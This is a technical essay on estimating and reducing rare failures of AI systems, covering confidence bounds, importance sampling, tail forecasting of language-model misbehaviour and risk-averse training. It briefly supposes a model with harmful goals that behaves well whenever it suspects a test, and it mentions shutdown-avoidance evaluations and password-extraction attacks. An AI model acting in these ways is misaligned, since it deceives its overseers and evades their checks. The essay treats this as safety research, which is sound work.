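If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure in more than 95% of such tests. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.3%. Showing that a system fails less than once in ten million decisions takes about 30 million decisions without a failure, or 300 days at 100,000 decisions a day. If the system fails once during the test, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the test has to last 474 days.

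Even a system that meets the target will often fail such a test. If its true failure rate is half the target, it has only a 22% chance of completing the test without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate must be about 1/28 of the target. The trials also have to resemble real use, since 30 million decisions made in a dry summer are little evidence of how often the system will fail on ice.

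The table applies the 3/n rule to three targets.

| Target | Needed without a failure | Time |
|---|---:|---:|
| One failure in ten million decisions | 30 million decisions | 300 days at 100,000 a day |
| US drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles | 12.5 years for 100 cars |
| Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours | 3 billion hours | 34,000 years for ten copies |

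Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. Ten copies of a system that just met this target would run for about 114,000 years, on average, before one failed, and 10,000 copies would run for about 114 years.

The two NASA engineers also examined ways to avoid such long tests. One way is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In data on one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target only after 23 fixes, and the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years to appear. A second way is to have separate teams write several versions of the software and multiply their failure rates. That works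 only if the versions fail independently, and testing for independence at such low rates takes just as long.

Testing faster than real time helps more. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only about 1.3 years. Flight computers gain little from this because they already handle ten or more inputs a second. Language models benefit more because testers can run thousands of copies at once, but someone or something still has to judge whether each answer was a failure.

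### How far a car has to drive

The driving figures in the table come from *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the RAND research organisation. They are for a hypothetical fleet of 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, with no deaths. Injury rates are much easier to measure than death rates. The report gives 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, and at that rate about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

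Estimating a rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. If testers observe $x$ failures, the 95% margin of error is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ of the estimate, so a margin of 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars, and safer cars would need even longer.

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to the 275 million in the table. But the cars drove most of those miles in service, so most of the evidence came too late to inform the decision to deploy them. The software also changed along the way, which makes it less clear which version the evidence applies to.

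Engineers rarely start from complete ignorance, however. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list on system safety, objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only a car's mileage. It argues that nobody would build a car without precautions that give some confidence in its safety beforehand, and that driving then adds to that confidence. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that a system has a flaw that causes one failure per million decisions. A million decisions without a failure would reduce that estimate to about 4%, but an engineer who started at 50% would still think the chance was 27%. The conclusion therefore depends on the engineer's initial estimate as well as the test, and the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

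### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures common in a test and then corrects for having done so. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of an input $x$ in real use, $Q(x)$ its probability in the test, and $F(x)$ equal 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is then

$$\sum_x P(x)F(x)=\sum_x Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,F(x).$$

To estimate the right side, the tester draws inputs from $Q$, counts each failure as $P(x)/Q(x)$ and each success as zero, and takes the mean.

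Suppose a driverless car can fail only when heavy rain, a broken traffic light and roadworks coincide. If these conditions are independent and occur on one trip in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 100, they coincide on one trip in ten million. A simulator could give each condition a probability of one half, so that all three coincide on one simulated trip in eight. Each simulated failure is then weighted by the ratio of the real probability to the simulated one, $10^{-7}/0.125=8\times10^{-7}$. If the car fails on 50 of 1,000 simulated trips, the estimated failure rate is $50\times8\times10^{-7}/1{,}000=4\times10^{-8}$, or one trip in 25 million, with a standard error of about 14% of the estimate. At that rate, ordinary sampling would take an average of 25 million trips to produce one failure.

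The method requires the tester to know roughly where the failures are. Suppose the car also fails on one trip in a million because of low sun, and the simulator leaves low sun as rare as it is in life. The 1,000 simulated trips will almost certainly contain no such failure. The estimate would be 26 times too low, and the tester could not detect this from its standard error, which would still be small. The tester must also know $P(x)$, at least relative to $Q(x)$, which is easy for dice but hard for road traffic.

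### A comparison on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with extrapolation from a model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes between its input and its output. Wu and Hilton used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial sources of text, such as random English words. For each pair of model and source, they selected 256 tokens that the model output with a probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.

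They measured the true probabilities with 4.3 billion samples for each model and source, though the rarest outputs occur only about four times in that many samples. Each method under test could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have estimated the probability of these outputs as zero.

One version of importance sampling sampled input tokens more often if they tended to raise the target output's score, treating each position in the text separately. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk that favoured high-scoring inputs, so it could find tokens that mattered only in combination.

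The better of the two extrapolation methods split the activations from each run into two uncorrelated parts. It treated the parts as independent and combined the first part of every run with the second part of every run, which turned 65,536 real runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate was the share of these artificial runs that would produce the target output. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

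Both kinds of importance sampling gave better estimates than either extrapolation method. Pairing activations came next, and fitting a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. The random walk did best on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them. Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by its ratio to the true probability, with a loss of about 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. Scoring the error in orders of magnitude gave the same ranking.

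These experiments were simpler than a practical safety test would need to be. They drew each input token independently, although tokens in real text depend on one another. They also defined a failure as a single output token, whereas harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens or actions.

A more basic limit of importance sampling is that it requires finding some inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is infeasible, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to estimate at about $2^{-256}$, because the outputs behave as if they were random.

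### Estimates that need no example of failure

Wu and Hilton did this work at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) argues for estimates that don't depend on finding a harmful input. Such inputs may be too rare for testers to find, and users may later search harder than the testers did. A model with harmful goals might also behave well whenever it suspected a test. It would probably still misjudge the situation occasionally, and estimating that small chance could distinguish it from a harmless model.

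Suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active on one input in 100. If they are independent, the chance of all 20 is $(1/100)^{20}=10^{-40}$, which is far too low to measure by sampling. But the calculation depends heavily on independence. If a single cause switched on all 20 features once in a million inputs, the true probability would be at least $10^{-6}$. An analyst would have to find that cause in the network, which might be nearly as hard as finding a bad input.

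The proposal also needs an automatic detector of catastrophic outputs, which the Alignment Research Center did not know how to build. At that point, its methods had not outperformed importance sampling even on small models.

In 2025 the organisation narrowed its goal to outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs, as the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains. It achieved this for one type of network in May 2026. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied simple networks with random weights and random inputs drawn from a bell curve. (This is Wilson Wu, whereas Gabriel Wu wrote the earlier paper with Hilton.)

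The algorithm starts with the known distribution of inputs and calculates how each layer's weights change it, without running the network on any input. To keep the calculation manageable, it describes the activations by a limited set of cumulants, which include their averages and covariances. Higher-order cumulants measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve, and tracking more of them makes the estimate more accurate but slower to compute.

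For a network with $w$ neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, the best version needs about $1/w$ as much computation as sampling for the same accuracy, provided the network is wide enough and the required accuracy is high. In tests with 256 neurons per layer and four hidden layers, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth as much computation as sampling.

The advantage was larger for rare outputs. Wu and colleagues estimated the probability that an output would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. Ordinary sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below one in 5,695. The new algorithm had a typical error of less than 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, or about two in a million. It beat all the alternatives tested until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

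These results don't yet apply to any system in use. The networks were untrained, and the most detailed versions of the algorithms did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. The algorithms also often take longer to run than sampling, despite needing fewer arithmetic operations, because nobody has optimised them for hardware.

According to *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the main difficulty with trained networks is that training can make particular high-order departures from a bell curve very important. An algorithm would need some kind of advice about which departures to track, which ARC hopes to get by monitoring training as it happens. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher admits that the team doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. The team has also done little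 work on real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot, whose distribution nobody can write down as a formula. ARC has launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A method from extreme value theory already works on commercial language models. The theory describes the largest value in a sample, much as the central limit theorem describes the average. Averages of many independent draws usually follow a bell curve, while the largest of many draws, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three families of distribution. Power laws lead to the Fréchet family, many distributions with a firm upper limit lead to the reversed Weibull family, and bell curves, exponential curves and many others lead to the Gumbel family.

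The Gumbel case is convenient for forecasting because, far enough into the tail, the logarithm of the share of values above a level falls roughly linearly as the level rises. A forecaster can fit a line to the highest observed values and extend it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this to language models. A model's answers vary, so a query that produces a safe answer once may produce a harmful one when repeated. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Testers can measure this probability even if no answer in the test was harmful. The forecast has five steps.

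1. Measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query, either by calculating the model's probability of giving one particular harmful answer or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises as $p$ does.
3. Rank the queries by score. Among $m$ queries, the $i$-th highest score marks the level that a share of roughly $i/m$ of all queries exceed.
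4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $a\psi+b$, to the logarithms of these shares.
5. Extend the line to a share of $1/n$, which gives the forecast for the riskiest of $n$ queries in use:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

Suppose the line fitted to 1,000 test queries rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of queries. The first two rows of the table are within the range of the test, and the last two are forecasts.

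| Queries | Highest score | Highest elicitation probability |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |

A query that risky would probably produce the unwanted behaviour within a few dozen attempts, while the riskiest test query would take well over 1,000. The forecast is moderately sensitive to the slope. The last probability would be 3.6% if the score rose by 0.4 per tenfold increase beyond 1,000 queries, and 10.8% if it rose by 0.6.

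### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely models were to give out dangerous information. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 topics and divided them into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployment. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models. The baseline fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so typical queries influenced it as much as risky ones.

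The average error for the riskiest query was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of these probabilities were tiny because they referred to one exact wording, so even forecasts that were off by a large factor differed from the true value by less than 0.02.

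The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the forecast's average error from about 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, while the baseline hardly improved.

Small elicitation probabilities also add up over a large deployment, even when no single query is dangerous. Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test queries to forecast this combined risk. Their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

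Another test, smaller and more realistic, sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any that contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The average error for the riskiest query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. 75% of the time, the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half. In multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, the average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

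None of these forecasts extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, because checking them requires running the larger deployment. A forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would span six orders of magnitude.

### When the line is wrong

The method assumes that the tail stays straight as far as the forecast extends and that the test set includes the kinds of input that will be riskiest in use. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when these assumptions fail.

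They prove that the forecast's error has a random part that follows the same pattern for every model, apart from its scale. This part usually makes the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 test scores as about a one-in-1,000 event, but its true rarity, averaged on a logarithmic scale, is about one in 1,800. The fitted line therefore tends to rise too quickly, which may be why the forecasts of Jones and colleagues were more often too high than too low.

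The rest of the error depends on the model. If each tenfold increase in queries raises the highest score by more than the last one did, the tail curves upwards and the forecast is too low. If each raises it by less, the forecast is too high. The forecast is also too low if the test set is missing a risky kind of input.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on eleven models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, using real chatbot prompts labelled toxic in a public dataset. They defined a prompt's risk as the probability that the model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for a deployment only about eight times the size of the test set.

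This result is more worrying than the 34% of low forecasts in the earlier study. Jones and colleagues had another model generate the queries on each topic from a single instruction, so the queries may have been unusually uniform. Real prompts vary much more, so a test is more likely to miss rare and risky kinds. However, the first word of a reply is a narrow measure of harm, and all the prompts came from one dataset.

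Importance sampling could avoid some of these errors by making the rare kinds common in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. The danger would be slight if the failures were offensive words, but could be serious if the test involved an agent with access to real systems.

### Training models to have forecastable tails

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make the existing forecast more accurate. During training, they repeatedly split a set of inputs at random into a small test set and a large simulated deployment. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the test set and adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error.

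A model could satisfy this objective by becoming more dangerous, because raising the test scores also corrects a forecast that is too low. This happened in a training run that had no safeguard and kept the split fixed. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score.

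They tried it in two main settings, both designed so that the test set usually lacked the riskiest kind of input.

- In a password game, a language model with 600 million parameters had instructions never to reveal a password. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so 87% of test sets of 44 prompts would contain none, while 94% of deployments of 891 prompts would contain at least one. On passwords that the model had not seen in training, the squared error of the forecast fell by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to lower its risk reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.
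- In a simulated grid, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps and the rest had none. The squared error fell by a factor of 14, but ordinary training to maximise reward reduced it by a factor of 15. The new method was clearly better only after a statistical correction of both forecasts, when the factors were 52 and 26.

These factors are reductions in squared error, so the typical error fell by less, about eightfold in the password game and fourfold in the grid. Training also reduced the worst risk in both settings, so improving the forecasts did not require making the models less safe.

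The toxic prompts were harder, and in the first attempts the models stopped giving normal replies. A version of the training designed to change the model as little as possible kept the replies normal and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. It improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts.

Training a model against a risk score can make the score misleading, because the model may learn to fail in ways the score doesn't measure. In the password game, the score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later. To check, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from a larger model before and after training. The original model revealed the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none. That is reassuring for this game, but by the 3/n rule it shows only that the trained model's failure rate on such prompts is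 below about one in 2,700.

The method has been tried on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and it requires a large set of scored inputs for training. A developer who already has such a set for one deployment has less need to forecast that deployment's failure rate. The method would be most useful to someone who needs many forecasts for similar tasks and can run only a small test each time.

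### Kinds of input that the test set lacks

Suppose two chatbots respond identically to ordinary prompts, but one of them complies with any request in an obscure dialect. If one prompt in 100,000 is in that dialect, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none. The two chatbots would then have the same test scores, so any forecast based on those scores would be the same for both. A deployment of a billion prompts would include about 10,000 in the dialect, so the forecast would be badly wrong for at least one of the chatbots, whatever curve the forecaster fits.

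Training for forecastable tails doesn't remove this limit. It worked in the password game because the training data contained the optimised attacks, even though most of the test sets did not. Schwarzer and Niekum tested their models only on the kinds of input used in training. A model could still behave in any way on a dialect missing from both the training data and the test set.

A change in who uses the system causes a similar problem. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, but attackers adapt their queries to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even a very small overall difference between two distributions can produce an arbitrarily large difference between their highest scores if the deployment is big enough.

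Testers can at least estimate how common the kinds of prompt missing from a test set are. By the 3/n rule, a kind that is absent from 1,000 representative prompts probably makes up less than 0.3% of prompts in use. Testers can estimate the combined share of all the missing kinds with Turing's estimator, as Kalai and colleagues did for birthdays. If 20 of the 1,000 prompts are the only ones of their kind, about 2% of future prompts will belong to missing kinds. In a deployment of a billion prompts, the test scores would provide no direct information about roughly 20 million of them.

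## Training against the worst cases

To lower a model's failure rate through training, developers can replace the average loss with an objective that gives bad cases more weight than their frequency alone would. The best-known options are conditional value at risk, distributionally robust optimisation and tilted loss, which are closely related. Researchers have begun to train language models this way, mostly to reduce failures that are uncommon but still appear in a batch of a few hundred outputs.

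### The average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over a chosen worst fraction of cases. It comes from finance, where banks use it to work out how much money to hold against losses. Royset (2024), in *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, calls it the superquantile and describes its spread to engineering and machine learning.

Suppose policy A loses 1 with probability 0.99 and 50 with probability 0.01, while policy B always loses 2. Policy A has an average loss of 1.49, so a system that minimises expected loss chooses A. The worst 5% of A's outcomes consist of all the losses of 50, which make up 1% of the total, and enough losses of 1 to fill the other 4%. Their average is

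$$\frac{0.01\times50+0.04\times1}{0.05}=10.8.$$

The worst 5% of B's outcomes still average 2, so CVaR prefers B. It would prefer B for any worst fraction below 49%.

Training on the worst cases looks awkward, because which cases are worst changes whenever the model does. Rockafellar and Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that avoids having to find them first. With $\beta$ for the worst fraction, $L$ for the loss and $c$ for a trial threshold, it is

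$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\beta(L)=\min_{c}\left\{c+\frac1\beta\,E\big[\max(0,\,L-c)\big]\right\}.$$

For policy A and $\beta=0.05$, the formula gives 29.8 at a threshold of 0 and 18 at a threshold of 10. Its lowest value is at a threshold of 1, where it gives $1+20\times0.01\times49=10.8$. The best threshold marks the boundary of the worst 5%. A developer can therefore adjust the threshold and the model together, using the same methods that minimise an average.

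### Allowing for wrong probabilities

Distributionally robust optimisation starts from a different worry, that the probabilities themselves may be wrong. The developer chooses a set $\mathcal Q$ of plausible distributions and looks for the model whose worst expected loss over that set is lowest:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;E_{\omega\sim Q}\big[L(\omega,\theta)\big].$$

CVaR is a special case, corresponding to the set of all distributions that multiply the probability of each outcome by at most $1/\beta$, which is 20 for the worst 5%. For policy A, the worst such distribution raises the probability of losing 50 from 1% to 20%, so the expected loss is again $0.2\times50+0.8\times1=10.8$.

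Royset illustrates this with two imaginary decision makers who make the same choices for different reasons. Mr. Averse trusts the probabilities but dislikes bad outcomes, while Ms. Ambiguous cares only about averages but distrusts the probabilities. In the example, A has a lower expected loss than B only if the probability of losing 50 is below one in 49, or about 2%. If a developer estimates this probability at 1% but it might be more than twice as high, the developer has a reason to choose B even without being averse to risk.

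The cap on weights also means that if some kind of case makes up at least 5% of the data, its average loss cannot exceed the CVaR over the worst 5%. A driving model with a low CVaR must therefore do reasonably well at night if at least 5% of the examples are from night-time, even if nobody has labelled them. *A Survey of Learning Criteria Going Beyond the Usual Risk* (Holland and Tanabe, 2023) describes a similar use of robust optimisation to protect groups of people whom the developers cannot identify. Ordinary reweighting, by contrast, requires someone to pick out the cases that deserve more weight.

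Another common choice of $\mathcal Q$ is the set of all distributions within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence of the estimated one. With a limit of 0.1 nats, the probability of losing 50 can rise to about 8%, so policy A's worst expected loss is 4.9.

### Tilted loss

CVaR ignores every case outside the worst fraction. Tilted loss keeps them all and gives each a weight that grows exponentially with its loss. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, define it for $n$ examples as

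$$\frac1t\,\log\left(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{tL_i}\right),$$

where $t$ is the tilt. When training adjusts the model, example $i$ has a weight proportional to $e^{tL_i}$. As the tilt approaches zero, the formula approaches the ordinary average, and for a very large tilt it approaches the largest single loss. A negative tilt does the opposite and reduces the influence of large losses.

The table compares these objectives for the two policies. The middle column shows the share of the training weight on the loss of 50.

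| Objective | Score of policy A | Weight on the loss of 50 | Preferred policy |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Average | 1.49 | 1% | A |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 10.8 | 20% | B |
| Robust, divergence up to 0.1 nats | 4.9 | 8% | B |
| Tilted, $t=0.01$ | 1.63 | 1.6% | A |
| Tilted, $t=0.1$ | 9.5 | 58% | B |

(Policy B scores 2 on all of them.)

A suitable tilt depends on the units of the loss. If a company records losses in pence instead of pounds, every loss is 100 times larger, so a tilt of 0.1 has the same effect as a tilt of 10 did before. Minimising CVaR leads to the same choice in either unit.

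Tilting and robust optimisation are also linked by a formula that Holland and Tanabe give. The worst expected loss over all distributions within a divergence of $\varepsilon$ equals the smallest value of $\varepsilon/t$ plus the tilted loss, over all positive tilts $t$. For policy A and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ nats, the best tilt is about 0.044, which gives the 4.9 in the table. The best tilt changes as the model does, so training with a fixed tilt isn't quite the same as robust training.

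### How much weight a very rare event gets

CVaR over the worst 5% of cases multiplies an event's weight by at most 20. An event with a probability of $10^{-7}$ and a loss of 50 contributes 0.000005 to the average loss and at most 0.0001 to the CVaR, so preventing it would barely lower either one. An event this rare has a noticeable effect on training only if its loss is huge.

In the guard example, guarding has a loss of 1 on every decision, and the event has a probability of one in ten million. The table shows how much harm the event must do before each objective favours guarding.

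| Objective | Guarding is better if the event's loss exceeds |
|---|---:|
| Average | 10 million |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 500,000 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 10,000 |
| Tilted, $t=0.1$ | about 140 |
| Robust, divergence up to 0.1 nats | about 100 |

The last row may be surprising, since the same robust objective was milder than CVaR for policy A. Kullback–Leibler divergence gives very little weight to errors about rare events, which is also why maximum likelihood hardly penalises them. A limit of 0.1 nats allows the event's probability to rise from one in ten million to almost 1%. Although CVaR may ignore a remote disaster, the robust objective would then guard against an event with a loss of only 200, adding 50,000 times as much loss as it prevented on average.

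Deo (2025), in *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, proves that exaggeration of this kind is common. One widely used set contains every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the developer's original distribution. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. If losses follow a power law, the worst-case CVaR over this set grows faster than the original CVaR as the tail fraction shrinks, roughly as the original CVaR raised to a power greater than one. The mismatch is even worse for thinner tails. It arises because these sets include distributions with much heavier tails than the original.

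To remedy this, Deo uses extreme value theory to estimate the shape of the tail from moderately extreme data, then excludes distributions with heavier tails than the estimate. On records of Danish fire losses and stock returns, this method exaggerated the risk much less than the standard sets did, without understating it. But it assumes that the tail keeps the same shape further out, as the forecasts in the previous section did.

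A developer could instead use CVaR with a much smaller worst fraction. To raise the weight of a one-in-ten-million event by a factor of ten million, training would have to use only the worst ten-millionth of cases, and it would need ten million samples to find one of them.

### Risk-averse training of language models

Developers often improve a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The usual objective is the average score, which means that high scores on many pleasant answers can offset a low score on a vicious one.

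*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) brought CVaR into this process. The method generates batches of answers, ranks them by score and eventually trains only on the lowest-scoring ones. It starts with whole batches and gradually discards more of the good answers, because a model trained only on its failures from the start might never learn to produce good answers.

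They tested the method on GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. In one task, the model had to complete a film review in a positive tone, even when the opening was scathing. In two others, it had to continue online text without being toxic. The table shows the average scores of GPT-2's completions for the worst prompts in each task. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Original model | Ordinary training | Risk-averse training |
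|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Toxicity, Jigsaw comments | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The improvement in toxicity was large compared with the variation between training runs. The result for film reviews is less certain because it comes from only three runs, with standard deviations of about 0.4 and 0.5. GPT-J showed a similar improvement on film reviews, from −1.51 to −1.11, in a single run.

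The risk-averse models were slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, was 47.4, compared with 44.3 for models trained the ordinary way. Training on a smaller fraction of cases, always the worst ones, raised both the reward and the perplexity.

These experiments test difficult prompts more than rare failures. Scathing openings are hard to continue cheerfully, but they were common in the test prompts. The results show that CVaR can shift training towards hard cases, but not that it reduces failures that occur once in a million answers.

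### One model with an adjustable level of caution

A model trained in this way has a fixed level of caution, but a medical service may want more caution than a story-writing app. Liu, Wu and colleagues (*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, 2026) trained a single model that takes the worst fraction as an extra input, so a user can change it without retraining. The setting controls how the model blends several small sets of extra parameters. For the main test model, which has 70 million parameters, the method added 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

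The method uses the optimisation formula above instead of ranking answers, and a second network learns the threshold for each prompt. The researchers trained the model on five fractions of worst answers, between 10% and 90%, then tested it on other fractions in between. On a task of avoiding harmful answers, it scored 8.54 on the worst 20% of answers and 9.19 on the worst 80%. This was almost as good as models trained separately for each of those fractions, which scored 8.58 and 9.21.

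The same tests include models with a fixed level of caution, which show how training against the worst cases affects more typical answers. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Answers scored | Trained on the worst 10% | Trained on the worst 90% |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Avoiding harm | Worst 20% | 8.48 | 5.57 |
| Avoiding harm | Worst 80% | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Avoiding toxicity | Worst 20% | −0.105 | −0.292 |
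| Avoiding toxicity | Worst 80% | −0.086 | −0.094 |
| Positive film reviews | Worst 20% | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Positive film reviews | Worst 80% | 0.79 | 0.89 |

Training on the worst 10% greatly improved the worst answers in all three tasks. It made the broader set of answers worse only for film reviews, where the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. A harmful answer is a failure whatever the other answers are like, so perhaps there was little to lose by concentrating on the worst ones.

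Liu and colleagues acknowledge that these scores come from automatic reward models, which a language model can learn to score well on without improving its answers. Judgments from a separate language model mostly matched the scores, but no people judged the answers.

When the worst fraction is set to 10%, the objective gives a bad answer at most ten times its usual weight. It also applies CVaR separately to each prompt's answers and then averages over prompts, so a rare kind of prompt that always produces a terrible answer gets no extra weight.

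### Searching for a model's rare bad outputs

Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model happens to produce it. As the model improves, it produces fewer bad outputs and has fewer chances to learn from them. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) address this problem by training a second model to find bad outputs.

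If $p(s)$ is the probability that the main model produces an output $s$, and $r(s)$ is its reward, the second model tries to sample outputs in proportion to

$$p(s)\,e^{-\beta r(s)}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how strongly the search favours low rewards. This is the same exponential weighting as in tilted loss, with the negative reward as the loss. The weighting favours bad outputs that the main model might still produce. Training then lowers the main model's probability of those outputs while still raising its average reward. The second model also keeps learning, so it can follow the main model's failures as they change.

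In a small experiment, the language model DistilGPT2 continued the words "This man is a" with at most two tokens, few enough to calculate the exact probability of a swear word. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that probability quickly at first, then barely lowered it further. The new method kept lowering it, to a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

Zhao and colleagues then trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on 20,000 prompts, some designed to provoke bad answers. Each training step took about twice as much computation as usual, so they gave the new method half as many steps. It still achieved better trade-offs between average reward and the rate of very bad outputs. The models also seemed to resist deliberate attacks better, though that test used only ten prompts.

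The advantage depended on the amount of training. In settings where the models still had a lot to learn, ordinary training with twice as many steps did much better. A model that already rarely misbehaves may also give the second model too little to learn from, which could be a problem for the largest commercial models. The second model also learns to be harmful, so someone could misuse it if it leaked.

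The tests measured the rate of bad outputs with ordinary samples, 50,000 for each of the smaller models. By the 3/n rule, even finding no bad outputs in 50,000 samples would only show that a model's rate was below about one in 17,000. The method is designed for much rarer failures, but showing that it reduces them would require one of the estimation methods from the previous section.

### Wasted samples and lower average performance

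CVaR over the worst 5% discards 95% of the samples in each batch. To learn from as many cases as ordinary training does, a developer needs 20 times as many samples, which takes a lot of computation when each one is a long answer from a large model. Zhao and colleagues give this as a reason for learning where to look for the worst cases. Tilted loss uses every sample, and the methods that Li and colleagues developed for it took no more than two to three times as long as ordinary training.

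Focusing on bad outcomes can also sacrifice a lot of average performance for a small improvement in the worst cases. Royset describes a firm choosing between two uncertain costs, where a negative cost is a profit. The first is equally likely to be anywhere from −1.5 to 1, and the second anywhere from −8 to 2. The first averages −0.25 overall and 0.75 over the worst 20% of outcomes, while the second averages −3 overall and 1 over the worst 20%. A firm minimising CVaR would therefore choose the first, giving up 2.75 in average profit to save an average of 0.25 in the worst 20% of cases.

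Combining the two measures avoids such extreme choices. If the firm minimises a weighted sum of the average and the CVaR, it chooses the second option unless CVaR has more than about 92% of the weight. Liang and Yu (2026), in *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees*, apply such a mixture to image generators. Their method steers the generator while it makes each image, without retraining it. In tests with Stable Diffusion, the worst images improved and average quality remained competitive. The scores measured how attractive or compressible the images were, so the tests provide little evidence about safety.

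### Wrong labels and exaggerated forecasts

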